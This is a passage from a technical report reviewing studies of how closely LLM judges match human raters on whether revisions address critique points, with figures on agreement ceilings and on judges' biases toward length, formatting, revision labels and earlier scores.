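
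Agreement seems harder to reach in peer review. The annotators in *CLAIMCHECK* barely agreed on whether a reviewer's criticism was well founded. It is probably easier to agree on the narrower question of whether the authors then acted on that criticism, but the study gives no direct evidence about this.

### How noisy labels limit a judge's score

Disagreement between people also limits how well a model judge can appear to do. If a rater gives the right verdict on 95% of points, a judge that is always right will agree with the rater on only 95% of them, and the other 5% will count as the judge's mistakes.

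An equation from Gwet makes it possible to estimate this limit. If two raters are right with probabilities *A* and *B*, whether the correct answer is "yes" or "no", and their errors are independent, then:

agreement = *A* × *B* + (1 − *A*) × (1 − *B*)

Two raters who are each right 95% of the time will agree on about 90% of points, counting both the points they both get right and the few they both get wrong. Agreement was 0.90 in the two studies of 200 points, so if the raters were equally good, each was right about 94.7% of the time. A perfect judge would therefore agree with either rater about 94.7% of the time, more often than the raters agree with each other. Agreement between people is a useful comparison for a judge, but it isn't the highest score a judge can reach.

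The limit on kappa can be much lower. A perfect judge would reach a kappa of 0.89 with one rater in the second study, where the verdicts are balanced, but only 0.63 in the first, where nearly all the verdicts are "yes". A researcher might therefore reject a judge that had made no mistakes. Under these assumptions, about half of each rater's 20 "no" verdicts in the first study are wrong, because a small error rate among so many addressed points produces about as many false "no" verdicts as true ones.

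Combining raters raises the limit. If three people who are each right 95% of the time vote on every point, the majority is right about 99% of the time. This works for slips, which different raters make on different points. It doesn't help when all three mistake the same empty heading for a real revision. The raters then agree more than their accuracy warrants, and a judge that makes the same mistake will score higher than one that doesn't. Voting also doesn't help with "less promotional", because the majority vote only reflects which reading is more popular, and a judge that adopts the other reasonable reading will still lose marks.

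## How closely model judges match human verdicts

A judge's scores are useful only if its verdicts usually match those of careful human raters. Few studies have checked this on revisions. In larger tests of a related task, deciding whether an answer meets each requirement of an instruction, judges matched human verdicts less closely.

### Code changes after a review

Sun and colleagues carried out the most detailed check. They collected 22,326 comments from AI reviewing tools and kept 4,486, excluding mostly comments that were not in English or that concerned changes that never became part of the project. They then added 1,166 comments by human reviewers of the same projects.

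Their judge works in two stages. In the first, a model classifies each comment by whether it raises a specific issue that a programmer could act on. Praise and mere summaries get the label "none", and advice such as "test thoroughly" gets "general". The remaining comments are labeled "valid", and the model lists the issues in each. In the second stage, a model compares this list with later changes to the same file and judges whether the programmer addressed all, some or none of the issues. A fourth answer, "uncertain", is mainly for files that the programmer deleted or rewrote heavily.

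To obtain reference verdicts, Sun and colleagues sampled 150 comments on files that had later changed. Fifty came from tools that comment on whole files, 50 from tools that comment on particular lines and 50 from human reviewers. The researchers used nine of the comments to agree on labelling rules. One of them and a graduate student from outside the team then each labelled the other 141 independently. Their agreement over all six labels, measured by kappa, was 0.67 on comments from the whole-file tools, 0.73 on those from the line-by-line tools and 0.76 on those from human reviewers. A third person settled the disagreements.

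In spring 2025 they tested eight models as judges, running each five times. The table shows the most accurate three at each stage.

| Stage | Accuracy of the best three models |
|---|---|
| Is the comment valid? | GPT-4.1 94.5%, DeepSeek-V3 94.0%, Claude 3 Sonnet 93.2% |
| Did the programmer address it? | DeepSeek-R1 95.4%, o3-mini 92.4%, o4-mini 91.3% |

The best combination was GPT-4.1 followed by o3-mini, even though DeepSeek-R1 had scored higher at the second stage. This is possibly because each model's second-stage score covered only the comments that model had correctly recognised as valid, so the models were scored on slightly different sets of comments.

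The next table gives the results for the winning pair. Macro-F1 gives a rare label as much weight as a common one. In the last two columns, "addressed" means the programmer dealt with at least one issue, and every other label counts as "not addressed".

| Source of the comments | Six labels: accuracy | Six labels: macro-F1 | Addressed or not: accuracy | Addressed or not: macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
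| Whole-file tools | 83.6% | 78.1% | 92.0% | 90.5% |
| Line-by-line tools | 89.2% | 83.4% | 91.6% | 91.2% |
| Human reviewers | 85.6% | 62.4% | 90.8% | 87.6% |
| Average | 86.1% | 74.6% | 91.5% | 89.8% |

The low 62.4% rests on very few comments. Programmers had fully addressed 39 of the 50 comments from human reviewers, and only one valid comment was clearly unaddressed. One mistake on a label that rare can sharply lower its F1 score. The sample also has too few unaddressed comments to show much about how well the judge detects when a programmer ignores a human reviewer.

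The 91.5% accuracy on the main question is good but probably a little optimistic, because the researchers chose the winning pair on the same 150 comments used to measure it. One of the researchers later examined 250 more comments and saw similar patterns, but the paper gives no accuracy for those.

The paper also reports 97% accuracy across all 5,652 comments, but this figure needs more caution. In 3,691 cases the file never changed after the comment, and Sun and colleagues counted all of these as correctly labelled "not addressed". That is reasonable unless the programmer made the fix in another file, but detecting an unchanged file doesn't require a language model. The judge labelled only about 17% of the comments as addressed, so by its labels, answering "not addressed" every time would have been right about 83% of the time.

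When few comments are addressed, even a small error rate matters. Of the comments from whole-file tools, 467 were on files that later changed, and at an 8% error rate the judge would have misjudged about 37 of them. The judge counted about 126 of these tools' 3,604 comments as addressed, or 3.5%. If every mistake went in the same direction, the true rate could be as low as about 2.5% or as high as about 4.5%. Programmers clearly ignored most of this advice, but the exact rate is much less certain than a reader might expect from a judge described as "97% accurate".

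### Pupils' essays and scientific paragraphs

The 2024 study by Li and colleagues of essay revisions by fifth and sixth graders, described earlier, is now mainly of historical interest because its judge was GPT-4. GPT-4 scored 600 revisions from 0 to 3, using three prompts.

| Prompt or raters | Exact agreement | Quadratic weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric listing typical revisions for each score | 52.0% | 0.60 |
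| Same rubric, plus a successful example with a rater's reasons | 54.5% | 0.60 |
| Sequence of scoring steps, plus a successful example | 36.3% | 0.46 |
| Two human raters, for comparison | 82–83% | 0.74–0.75 |

Human raters gave 215 of the 600 revisions a score of 1, so a judge that always answered 1 would have matched them 35.8% of the time. GPT-4 with the third prompt matched them only slightly more often. It could still tell better revisions from worse ones to some extent, since its weighted kappa was above 0, the value that always answering 1 would give.

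Agreement also depended on the kind of feedback. With the second prompt, weighted kappa was 0.77 when the main request was to add evidence, but 0.54 when pupils had to explain their evidence. Someone checking for added evidence can look for new facts from the article, whereas judging an explanation requires a standard for a good one. People may also have found explanations harder to judge, but the study didn't measure human agreement separately for each kind of feedback.

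Some of the disagreement was about that standard. GPT-4 tended to give lower scores to revisions that people had given full marks, a 3. In one essay, a pupil improved an explanation about health and added evidence about pollution, but the reasoning was repetitive and not very clear. The rater gave it a 3, and GPT-4 gave it a 2. The raters had considered what to expect from children aged 10 to 12. A model judge can't be expected to match them unless its instructions tell it to do the same.

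Jourdan, Boudin and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Reliable Evaluation Metrics for Scientific Text Revision*, studied a question closer to this report's. They had six models revise 258 paragraphs from scientific papers, following two instructions for each. Ten researchers then compared 1,548 pairs of revisions and said whether each revision followed the instruction strictly, followed it but made additional changes, or didn't follow it. Kappa on this question was only 0.54 on the 129 pairs that two people rated.

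Five models answered the same question as judges. The last column merges the two kinds of "yes".

| Judge | Accuracy with three answers | Accuracy with two answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 84.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 66.7% | 82.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.4% | 80.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.0% | 75.3% |

The best figures in the last column may be only slightly higher than a judge would get by always answering "yes". In 530 of the pairs, one revision followed the instruction and the other didn't, so at least 530 of the 3,096 revisions deserved a "no". Always answering "yes" would therefore have been right at most 83% of the time, and less often if both revisions failed in some of the other pairs.

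Those 530 pairs are better evidence of the judges' ability. When asked to choose the better revision, they picked the one that had followed the instruction 82% of the time on average, and a judge can't achieve that by giving every revision the same verdict.

Accuracy fell sharply when the judges also had to detect changes beyond the request, which is another reason to record those changes separately from the verdict. Showing the judges the paper's own revised paragraph didn't help. GPT-4o scored 63.0% with three answers and stayed at 84.7% with two.

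Formulas that measure overlap with the paper's own revision cannot replace a judge. Jourdan and colleagues tried six common ones, and five of them scored an unchanged copy of the original paragraph higher than the average revision from any model.

### Agreeing with a verdict already given

In the study of research agents, Chen and colleagues report that two of the researchers agreed with their judge, GPT-4.1-mini, about 96% of the time. They sampled 30 criteria that the judge had rated as satisfied before revision and less well satisfied afterwards, which gave 60 verdicts, one per criterion for each version. The two researchers marked whether they agreed, partly agreed or disagreed with each verdict, and partial agreement received half credit. Agreement was 95.0% for the first versions and 96.7% for the revisions.

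The 96% agreement is probably higher than it would have been if the two researchers had scored the reports without seeing the judge's verdicts. They saw each verdict first and were then asked whether they agreed with it. When the verdict is that a long report is missing something, a reader may find that plausible and not search the whole text. Readers also tend to accept a proposed verdict when the evidence is ambiguous.

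A bigger problem is that the researchers chose all 30 criteria from cases where the judge had reported damage, so the check can reveal false alarms but not damage that the judge missed. Suppose 1,000 criteria were satisfied before revision and the judge reports that 300 were damaged. If all 300 reports are right but the judge missed another 100, a check like this one would still show perfect agreement, even though the true damage rate is 40% instead of 30%.

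The sample also left out the verdicts behind the finding that agents carried out over 90% of requests. Those verdicts concern items that the first report lacked and the feedback requested. The check included 30 verdicts that a criterion was satisfied, but all were about first versions. A judge could be reliable on first versions and still give too much credit to a revision that mentions a requested topic without covering it.

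The check does support the narrower claim that the judge was not wavering at random. A judge that did would often report damage where nothing had changed, and the researchers saw little sign of this. But reported damage is real only if both verdicts are right. If the 5.0% and 3.3% disagreement rates reflect errors on different criteria, about 8% of the reported damage would be false.

Many checks of this kind are also small. *PARASTUDENT* used 50 pairs to check its two-question judge. If a judge agrees with people on 90% of 50 independent items, the 95% confidence interval for its true agreement rate runs from about 79% to 96%. With 150 items, as in the code-review study, it runs from about 84% to 94%.

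### Verdicts on single requirements

*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested model judges on single requirements, with the verdicts yes, partial and no. A rater gives the same kind of verdict on the points of a critique, although the answers judged here are not revisions. For example, one instruction is to write two grammatical sentences without the letter "e". The answer ends with "a lone tree", so it meets the requirements for length and grammar but breaks the ban on "e".

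The benchmark has 141 instructions with 653 requirements. A small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, wrote the answers. Human annotators labelled 555 requirements yes, 65 no and 33 partial. Three people who labelled the same tenth of the instructions agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.88.

Lee and colleagues tested seven models, four of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for 11 judges in all. Their accuracy ranged from 0.77 to 0.86. A judge that ignored the text and always answered "yes" would have an accuracy of 0.85, nearly as high as the best of them, because it would be right on 555 of the 653 requirements. Its macro-F1 would be only 0.31, because its F1 would be 0.92 for "yes" and 0 for the other two labels.

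| Judge | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Requirements with a changed verdict in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 0.850 | 0.306 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning | 0.858 | 0.598 | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, without reasoning | 0.855 | 0.518 | 7.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, without reasoning | 0.853 | 0.529 | 24.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with reasoning | 0.848 | 0.603 | 14.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 0.828 | 0.637 | 5.2% |
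| Claude Haiku 4.5, without reasoning | 0.822 | 0.585 | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 0.809 | 0.616 | 14.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.770 | 0.441 | 35.4% |

Only three of the 11 judges were more accurate than always answering "yes", and the best of them got just five more requirements right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 14 fewer right but had the highest macro-F1. It would be the better choice for finding requests a writer didn't meet, but choosing a judge by accuracy alone would have ruled it out.

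All the judges were weakest on partial fixes. Most labelled "partial" cases "yes" more often than "partial". In the drug-trial summary, a judge that makes this error would give full credit to a revision that still says "cures" in one place. The strict share would then be too high, while the lenient share would stay the same. The size of the effect is uncertain because the benchmark has only 33 partial cases.

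The last column of the table shows how often each judge's verdicts changed between runs. Lee and colleagues ran each judge five times on the same material, with a setting that allows some randomness, and counted the requirements whose verdict changed at least once. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, two runs disagreed on an average of 7.4% of requirements. If those changes are independent, rescoring a five-point critique has about a 32% chance of changing at least one verdict with GPT-5.2, and about a 12% chance with Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning.

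A judge can be stable from run to run without being accurate. Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning was the most stable, but it was worse than several other judges at recognising failures and partial fixes. Step-by-step reasoning raised the macro-F1 of all four models tested with and without it, but made three of them less stable.

Reordering the requirements or the sections of the prompt, or formatting the list differently, also changed between 2.9% and 10.5% of verdicts, depending on the judge. These changes usually introduced about as many errors as they corrected, so most of the instability looks like noise. It will largely average out over a large study but can easily change the score of a single revision.

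### Comparing judges with fresh human raters

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen et al., 2026) contains 842 instructions and 6,011 answers from 16 models. Most of the labels come from people, and about three quarters of them are "followed". To set a human baseline for the judges, the researchers had people who had not helped build the benchmark do the same task.

| Judge | F1 for followed requirements | F1 for violated requirements |
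|---|---|---|
| People | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.84 | 0.25 |

Nearly every judge in the table is close to the human score on followed requirements, but scores on violated ones range from 0.25 to 0.68. The violation scores, in the second column, are the relevant ones for choosing a judge to find points a writer missed. People also did noticeably worse on violations, so 0.68 is closer to human performance than it first appears.

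The benchmark results also favor scoring each point separately. Wen and colleagues used the verdicts to rank several answers to the same instruction, then compared that ranking with the human one using Kendall's correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Gemini 3 Flash reached 0.57 when it checked each requirement and 0.51 when it compared whole answers. GLM-4.6 reached 0.42 and 0.27, respectively. People who checked each requirement reached 0.76.

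Running a judge several times and taking the majority verdict helped, but not always by much. With five votes, GLM-4.6 rose from 0.42 to 0.48, while Qwen-3-32B gained about 0.01. Neither improved further beyond seven votes.

The newest judges in these two benchmarks, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, are no longer the strongest models available. Their successors may well find more violations, given how far Gemini 3 Pro is ahead of the older Qwen-2.5-72B. But anyone relying on a newer judge needs to test it, because greater general ability doesn't show how often a model will mistake a partial fix for a complete one.

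### Why the figures differ so much

Agreement with people ranges from 36% to 96% in these studies, but much of that range comes from differences between the tests. The mix of labels alone can change a judge's accuracy. For example, a judge that is right on 95% of addressed points and 70% of unaddressed ones will be more accurate overall on a test with a larger share of addressed points.

| Share of points addressed | Accuracy | Accuracy of always "yes" | Macro-F1 |
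|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.925 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.825 | 0.50 | 0.82 |

The judge appears ten points more accurate on the first set, where it barely beats a judge that always answers "yes". Macro-F1 differs much less between the sets here, though it also depends on the mix of labels. A study that reports only accuracy should therefore also state how common each label was.

Agreement also tends to be higher when there are fewer possible answers, so GPT-4's 52% on the four-step essay scale can't be compared directly with the 91.5% on two labels in the code-review study.

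Some requests are harder to judge than others, and the best evidence for this comes from comparisons within a single study. In *IF-RewardBench*, judges did better on requirements about numbers and format than on those about style or social situation, where they were also furthest behind people. The essay study found a similar difference, with judges doing better at assessing whether a revision added evidence than whether it explained that evidence. A judge is therefore more likely to match human raters on "give the number of patients" than on "make the tone less promotional", a difference that an average over all the points of a critique would hide.

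The reference verdicts also depend on who gives them. The essay raters knew what to expect from children, and the raters of scientific paragraphs were researchers who write such papers. Most of the labels in *IF-RewardBench* came from college students, and Wen and colleagues removed instructions that needed highly specialised knowledge, so its results may be too optimistic for a statistician's critique of a trial report. People also disagree more on some tasks, which lowers the score any judge can reach.

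A judge may also be unable to do what the critic asked of the writer. In *IF-RewardBench*, judges ranked answers less accurately when stronger models had written them. Wen and colleagues think this is because these answers are better and differ less from one another. The requirements that a strong writer fails to meet may also be hard for a judge to check, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations. The answers in MCJudgeBench came from a much weaker model than most of its judges, so its results may not hold when the judge and the reviser are equally capable.

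Suppose a critic asks the writer of the drug-trial summary to recalculate the rate of side effects to include patients who dropped out. A judge that can't do the calculation can detect that the number changed but can't check whether it is correct. Writing the correct rate into the test, as with the 18 months in the earlier example, avoids this problem.

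## Whether judges favour longer and visibly changed revisions

When a model judge wrongly marks a critic's request as met, the reason may be that the revision is longer than the original, that it differs from the original in many places, or that the prompt says it is a revision. Any of these could change a verdict without changing whether the revision does what the critic asked.

Real fixes often make a revision longer and visibly different, so it is hard to tell whether a judge is responding to the fixes or to these features. Giving the number of patients and explaining "placebo-controlled" both lengthen the drug-trial summary, so a judge that merely favoured longer texts would often be right. A higher rate of "yes" verdicts for longer revisions is therefore not enough to show bias.

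### How matched pairs separate the causes

A matched pair is two revisions that deserve the same verdict but differ in one respect. Suppose the critic asked who paid for the trial, and neither revision names the funder.

| Suspected cause | How the second revision differs from the first |
|---|---|
| Length | It has three more sentences, on how trials work in general |
| Amount of change | It has the same length, but the writer has reworded eight more of the original sentences |
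| Revision label | The text is identical, but the prompt calls it the second version |

When neither revision names the funder, both verdicts should be "no", so any difference between them is an error. The test also needs pairs in which both revisions name the funder, because a judge could be too generous with one kind of revision and too harsh with another. Padding a revision also makes it differ more from the original. To isolate the effect of length, the test should show the judge only the revision, so that it can't react to the amount of change.

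Researchers can roughly check existing verdicts for length bias by comparing requests to add material with requests to cut it. A judge that favours length should wrongly mark requests to add as addressed and requests to cut as unaddressed, whereas a judge that is merely lenient will mark too many of both as addressed.

The order of two versions can also affect which one a judge prefers. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of similar length in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, they contradicted themselves by choosing the same position both times in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt's layout. Letting them answer "equal" and assess each criterion first reduced these contradictions considerably. A study that always shows the original first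 and the revision second can't distinguish a preference for revisions from a preference for second place.

### Length

The best-known early test is in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). Zheng, Chiang and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the items, and put the reworded list in front of the original, so that five items became ten with nothing new in them. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in two. All three models called a tie when the two answers were identical, so the preference came from the padding.

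More recent judges vary widely. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models 50 pairs of answers in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but added nothing, so the expected verdict was a tie. Other pairs had the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, which marks up headings, lists and bold type. In the table, a score of +0.44 means that the judge chose the longer answer more often than the shorter one, by 44 percentage points.

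| Judge | Longer over shorter | Markdown over plain prose |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Three of the five judges clearly favoured padding. The other two had negative scores, but with 50 pairs these could easily be chance, and it is reasonable to prefer the shorter answer when the padded one takes nearly three times as long to make the same point. In 25 further pairs, the shorter answer was a truncated copy of the longer one. All five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so even those that favoured padding usually detected missing content.

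Without matched pairs, judges' preference for length can look larger than it is. When Zarei and colleagues compared summaries of 200 news articles, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. After a program sent the summaries back for rewriting until they met a word limit, the longer one won 57%. Length evidently mattered, but 14 more words can also hold another fact, and the word limit removed extra facts along with extra words.

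Shortening a text may lower its rating more than lengthening it would raise the rating. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, tested four small models that judged how relevant a passage was to a search query. Another model wrote shorter and longer versions of the passages and checked that the meaning was the same. All four judges tended to rate the shortened passages lower, but they did not consistently rate the longer ones higher. Lengthening raised low initial ratings and sometimes lowered high ones.

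Part of that last pattern may be chance. When the judge rates a passage again, the lowest possible rating can only stay the same or rise, and the highest can only stay the same or fall. The lower ratings for short passages are harder to explain this way, although a shortened passage may have lost a detail that the checking model overlooked. The result suggests a risk to writers who follow a request to cut. If the critic wanted the opening of the drug-trial summary reduced to two sentences, a judge might mark down the shorter text on other points, even though the cut removed nothing relevant to them.

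Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, found that LLM judges did not reward padding. Six judges used a detailed rubric to score answers to 50 questions from 1 to 10, and most scored wordy versions slightly lower than the originals. GPT-4o's average fell from 9.12 to 8.78 for wordy versions and to 4.00 for versions with a planted factual error.

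But this test was unlikely to detect a preference for length. The original answers were the 50 that GPT-4o had rated highest, so padding could hardly raise their scores. Gao and colleagues also kept rewriting each padded answer until GPT-4o gave it at least 9, which discarded the padding that GPT-4o scored lowest. It is also unclear whether the rubric caused the penalty for such features, because they report a penalty of about the same size with a minimal prompt. The result does show that judges don't always give longer answers higher scores, and that they penalise wordiness far less than errors.

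People may be more sensitive to length than models. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found that, on one large set of essays, scores correlated with word count at 0.71 for human raters and 0.47 for Llama 3.1 70B. On another set, the model's scores correlated with length somewhat more strongly than human scores did. These correlations don't measure bias, since pupils who write longer essays often have more to say. But a judge that favours long texts may agree with human raters partly because the raters favour long texts too, and comparing its verdicts with theirs would not reveal this.

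### Whether yes/no verdicts on single points help

Length should influence a judge less when the judge answers a yes/no question about one point. If a critique asks a summary to name the funder, three sentences on how trials work can make the summary seem more thorough, but they don't name the funder. Length probably has more influence when the request is "explain 'placebo-controlled'", because a long passage on a related subject can pass for an explanation. A longer text also contains more sentences that the judge might mistake for the one it is looking for.

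None of the studies above tested this by padding revisions and asking judges whether the padded versions addressed a single request. Yu and colleagues provide indirect evidence. Their judges rated the same passages on a yes/no scale and on a four-step scale. The judges were more generous than people on 19% to 45% of passages with the yes/no scale and on 45% to 67% with the four-step scale, depending on the model and the set of passages.

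Much of that difference arises because four steps give a judge more ways to be slightly too generous, and most of the errors were slight. When Yu and colleagues merged the four steps into two afterwards, the judges overrated fewer passages than when they had answered yes or no directly. A judge with only two answers may say "yes" to a passage that it would otherwise have placed on a middle step. The same could happen with a half-finished revision, which is another reason to keep "partly" as an answer. Whether keeping it also weakens judges' preference for longer revisions is untested.

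### The revision label and earlier scores

A judge might give a text a higher score when told that it is a revision. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure this. Six models answered 500 questions, improved their own answers and then scored the improved versions, once alone and once with the revision history.

| Judge | Improved answer alone | With its history |
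|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 5.23 | 4.94 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8.31 | 8.45 |
| GPT-4o | 7.44 | 7.20 |
| GLM-4 | 7.64 | 7.73 |
| Claude 3.5 | 7.51 | 7.68 |
| Qwen2 | 7.29 | 7.39 |

Ye and colleagues write that judges consistently scored refined answers higher, but two of the six scored them lower when shown the history. The average change across the six is almost zero. The history contained the first answer, so the judge could compare the two versions, and it may have revealed that the judge had written both. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* warns that labelling a text as the judge's own, as self-revision systems often do, may distort the evaluation.

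Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, ran a much better controlled test. Anchoring is the pull that a number seen beforehand exerts on a later estimate. They had GPT-5.2 write 20 competent but unexceptional answers, five each in summarising, code review, creative writing and factual questions. Eight judges then rated every answer from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark, under three conditions:

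1. The prompt gave no history.
2. The prompt stated that the answer was a revision.
3. The prompt stated that it was a revision and added the number of the attempt and an earlier score.

The earlier score was a random number below 4, because the study imitates a workflow in which an answer that passes does not come back for another round. The judges didn't know the score was random. Each judge rated each answer 100 times per condition at each of four settings for randomness. Of the resulting 192,000 ratings, 185,271 were usable. Since the text never changed, the average ratings should not have changed. The next table compares the third condition with the first.

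| Judge | Change in rating | 95% interval | Change in share passed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −1.14 to −0.25 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.46 to −0.36 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.33 to −0.22 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −0.30 to −0.21 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.15 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −0.13 to −0.00 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | −0.05 to −0.00 | +0.1 |
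| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | −0.05 to +0.04 | +4.2 |

Ratings fell for seven of the eight judges by more than the choice of tasks would explain, though two of those drops were tiny. Neither increase in the last column is distinguishable from zero. Ratings fell least in code review, by an average of 0.05, compared with 0.28 to 0.34 for the other kinds of task.

This bias makes judges harsher on revisions. Suppose a judge would pass 70% of a set of revisions if it knew nothing about their history. After a drop of 22 points, it would pass 48% and send back more than half, including some that already met the standard. Someone who worries only about judges being too lenient would miss this and might blame the writers for failing to improve.

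Many answers had scored close to 5 without any history, so their ratings had more room to fall than to rise. To check whether this explained the drop, Kapetanovic and colleagues looked at the 60 combinations of judge and task in which the average rating without history was at least 3 and below 4.5. Ratings fell in 50 of them, and the average change across all 60 was a drop of 0.23, so the limit at the top of the scale can't be the whole explanation.

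### The label without a score

The revision label alone seems to have less effect. Kapetanovic and colleagues plot its effect for each judge and note that ratings were generally lower when the prompt also included the attempt number and earlier score. They give figures for two cases, both with GPT-4.1 as the judge. In one, a single creative writing task chosen because it showed a strong effect, the average rating was 5.00 without history, 4.80 with the label and 4.36 with the full history, so the label accounted for about a third of the drop.

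The other case involved real marketing messages that people had sorted into three categories by compliance with the rules. GPT-4.1 reclassified 222 messages that an older classifier had got wrong. It corrected 21.6% of them without history, 23.0% when the prompt called the task a revision, and 11.3% when the prompt also included the earlier wrong label. Calling the task a revision changed the result by three messages, whereas adding the wrong label halved the number of corrections. The effect therefore occurs with categories as well as numerical ratings, which matters for anyone collecting yes/no verdicts.

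The full history added both the attempt number and the earlier score, so the experiment can't show which of them lowered the ratings. In the creative-writing case, how high the earlier score was had almost no influence, which suggests that the presence of a failed attempt was enough. But on a summarising task, GPT-4.1's rating rose by about 0.27 for every extra point in the earlier score. The study didn't include earlier scores of 4 or more, which might raise ratings.

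In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had three newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, rate the writing in 90 texts from 0 to 10 under eight filenames, one of which ended in "_v2". Popov plots the scores for "_v2" but gives no average effect. The other labels, which named people or AI models as the source, typically moved scores by 0.1 to 0.2 points, but the effect depended heavily on the document. In an earlier round with four human-written texts, putting Claude's name in the filename instead of a rival's lowered Sonnet's rating of one text by 0.56 points and raised its rating of another by 0.75. The average effect can therefore be close to zero even when the errors on single texts are large, so a test of a revision label needs many documents.

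### Remedies that failed

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two changes to the prompt on the summarising task, again with GPT-4.1. One required the judge to analyse the answer criterion by criterion before scoring it. The other told the judge to ignore earlier scores, attempt numbers and anything else about the revision's history.

| Prompt | Rating without history | Rating with history | Difference |
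|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 |
| Analysis first | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 |
| Warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 |

Neither change reduced the difference. Analysis made it larger because it raised the rating without history and barely changed the rating with history. The warning raised both ratings by a similar amount, which brought the average with history above the pass mark. Someone who saw only the ratings with history could conclude that the warning had fixed the problem, so a remedy should be tested both with and without history.

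The warning did work on the marketing messages. For 219 messages that the older classifier had sorted correctly, adding a false earlier label to the prompt reduced GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the false label was included. One numerical task and one set of messages are too little evidence to show when a warning will help, so leaving the history out of the prompt is safer.

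### The amount of visible change

No published study of model judges or human raters seems to have varied the amount of editing while keeping the correct verdict the same. Several results come close, but each has another explanation.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues show that other differences between two texts can make it harder for a judge to detect the one that matters. When Gemini 3.1 Pro compared sound answers with nearly identical copies containing one planted fault, it chose the sound answer in 97% to 99% of cases, depending on the type of fault. But in the 205 pairs described earlier, where the two revisions differed in many ways, it failed to choose the repaired one 93 times.

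Those 205 faults were harder than most, but that can't account for all the failures. Gemini failed on only about 1.5% of the nearly identical pairs, or 30 in 2,000, and the 205 cases came from 2,000 faulty answers. Some of the 205 may be mislabelled, but the other edits probably made the fault easier to miss. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that revisions made without feedback had a larger share of stylistic edits, and concluded that the judge favours such edits. However, the judge never saw the faulty answer that both revisions started from, so although it may have favoured the style of the finished text, it can't have favoured a revision for how much had changed.

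The Markdown results in Soumik's table suggest that cosmetic changes can strongly affect judges' preferences. Two people who compared 30 of the Markdown pairs preferred the Markdown version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges preferred it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. A writer who turns paragraphs into bullet points and ignores the critique might therefore do well in an overall comparison. But the judges were again comparing two finished answers, with no original to measure them against.

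*From peer review nuances to best practices* (2026) compares first drafts of research papers with their final versions. With author names removed, the larger model from each of two families scored the final versions significantly higher, as expected if the papers had improved. Papers with low to middling scores from human reviewers tended to change the most, so a simple correlation between editing and scores would mix the effect of editing with the paper's initial quality.

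A proper test needs four revisions of the same draft, all of about the same length. For the request to explain "placebo-controlled", they could look like this:

| | Small edit | Large edit |
|---|---|---|
| Request met | Explains the term and changes nothing else | Gives the same explanation and rewords eight other sentences |
| Request not met | Rewords one unrelated sentence | Rewords the same eight sentences and leaves the term unexplained |

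A person should first confirm that the rewording hasn't changed whether the request is met. The judge then sees the original and one of the revisions, and decides only whether the revision meets the request. If it wrongly says "yes" more often in the bottom right cell than in the bottom left, it is treating visible change as evidence of compliance. If it wrongly says "no" more often in the top right cell than in the top left, the other edits are making it miss the explanation. Repeating the test without the original would show whether the judge reacts to the change itself or to something about the new wording.

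The test need not be very large. Suppose the verdict is "yes" only for the large edit in 15% of the bottom-row pairs, and only for the small edit in 5%. A test with about 155 bottom-row pairs, each from a different draft, would then have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The same revisions should also go to human raters, half of them with a marked-up comparison and half without. *The revision bias* by Garcia-Rada, John and colleagues (2019) reports experiments on how people react to revised versions.

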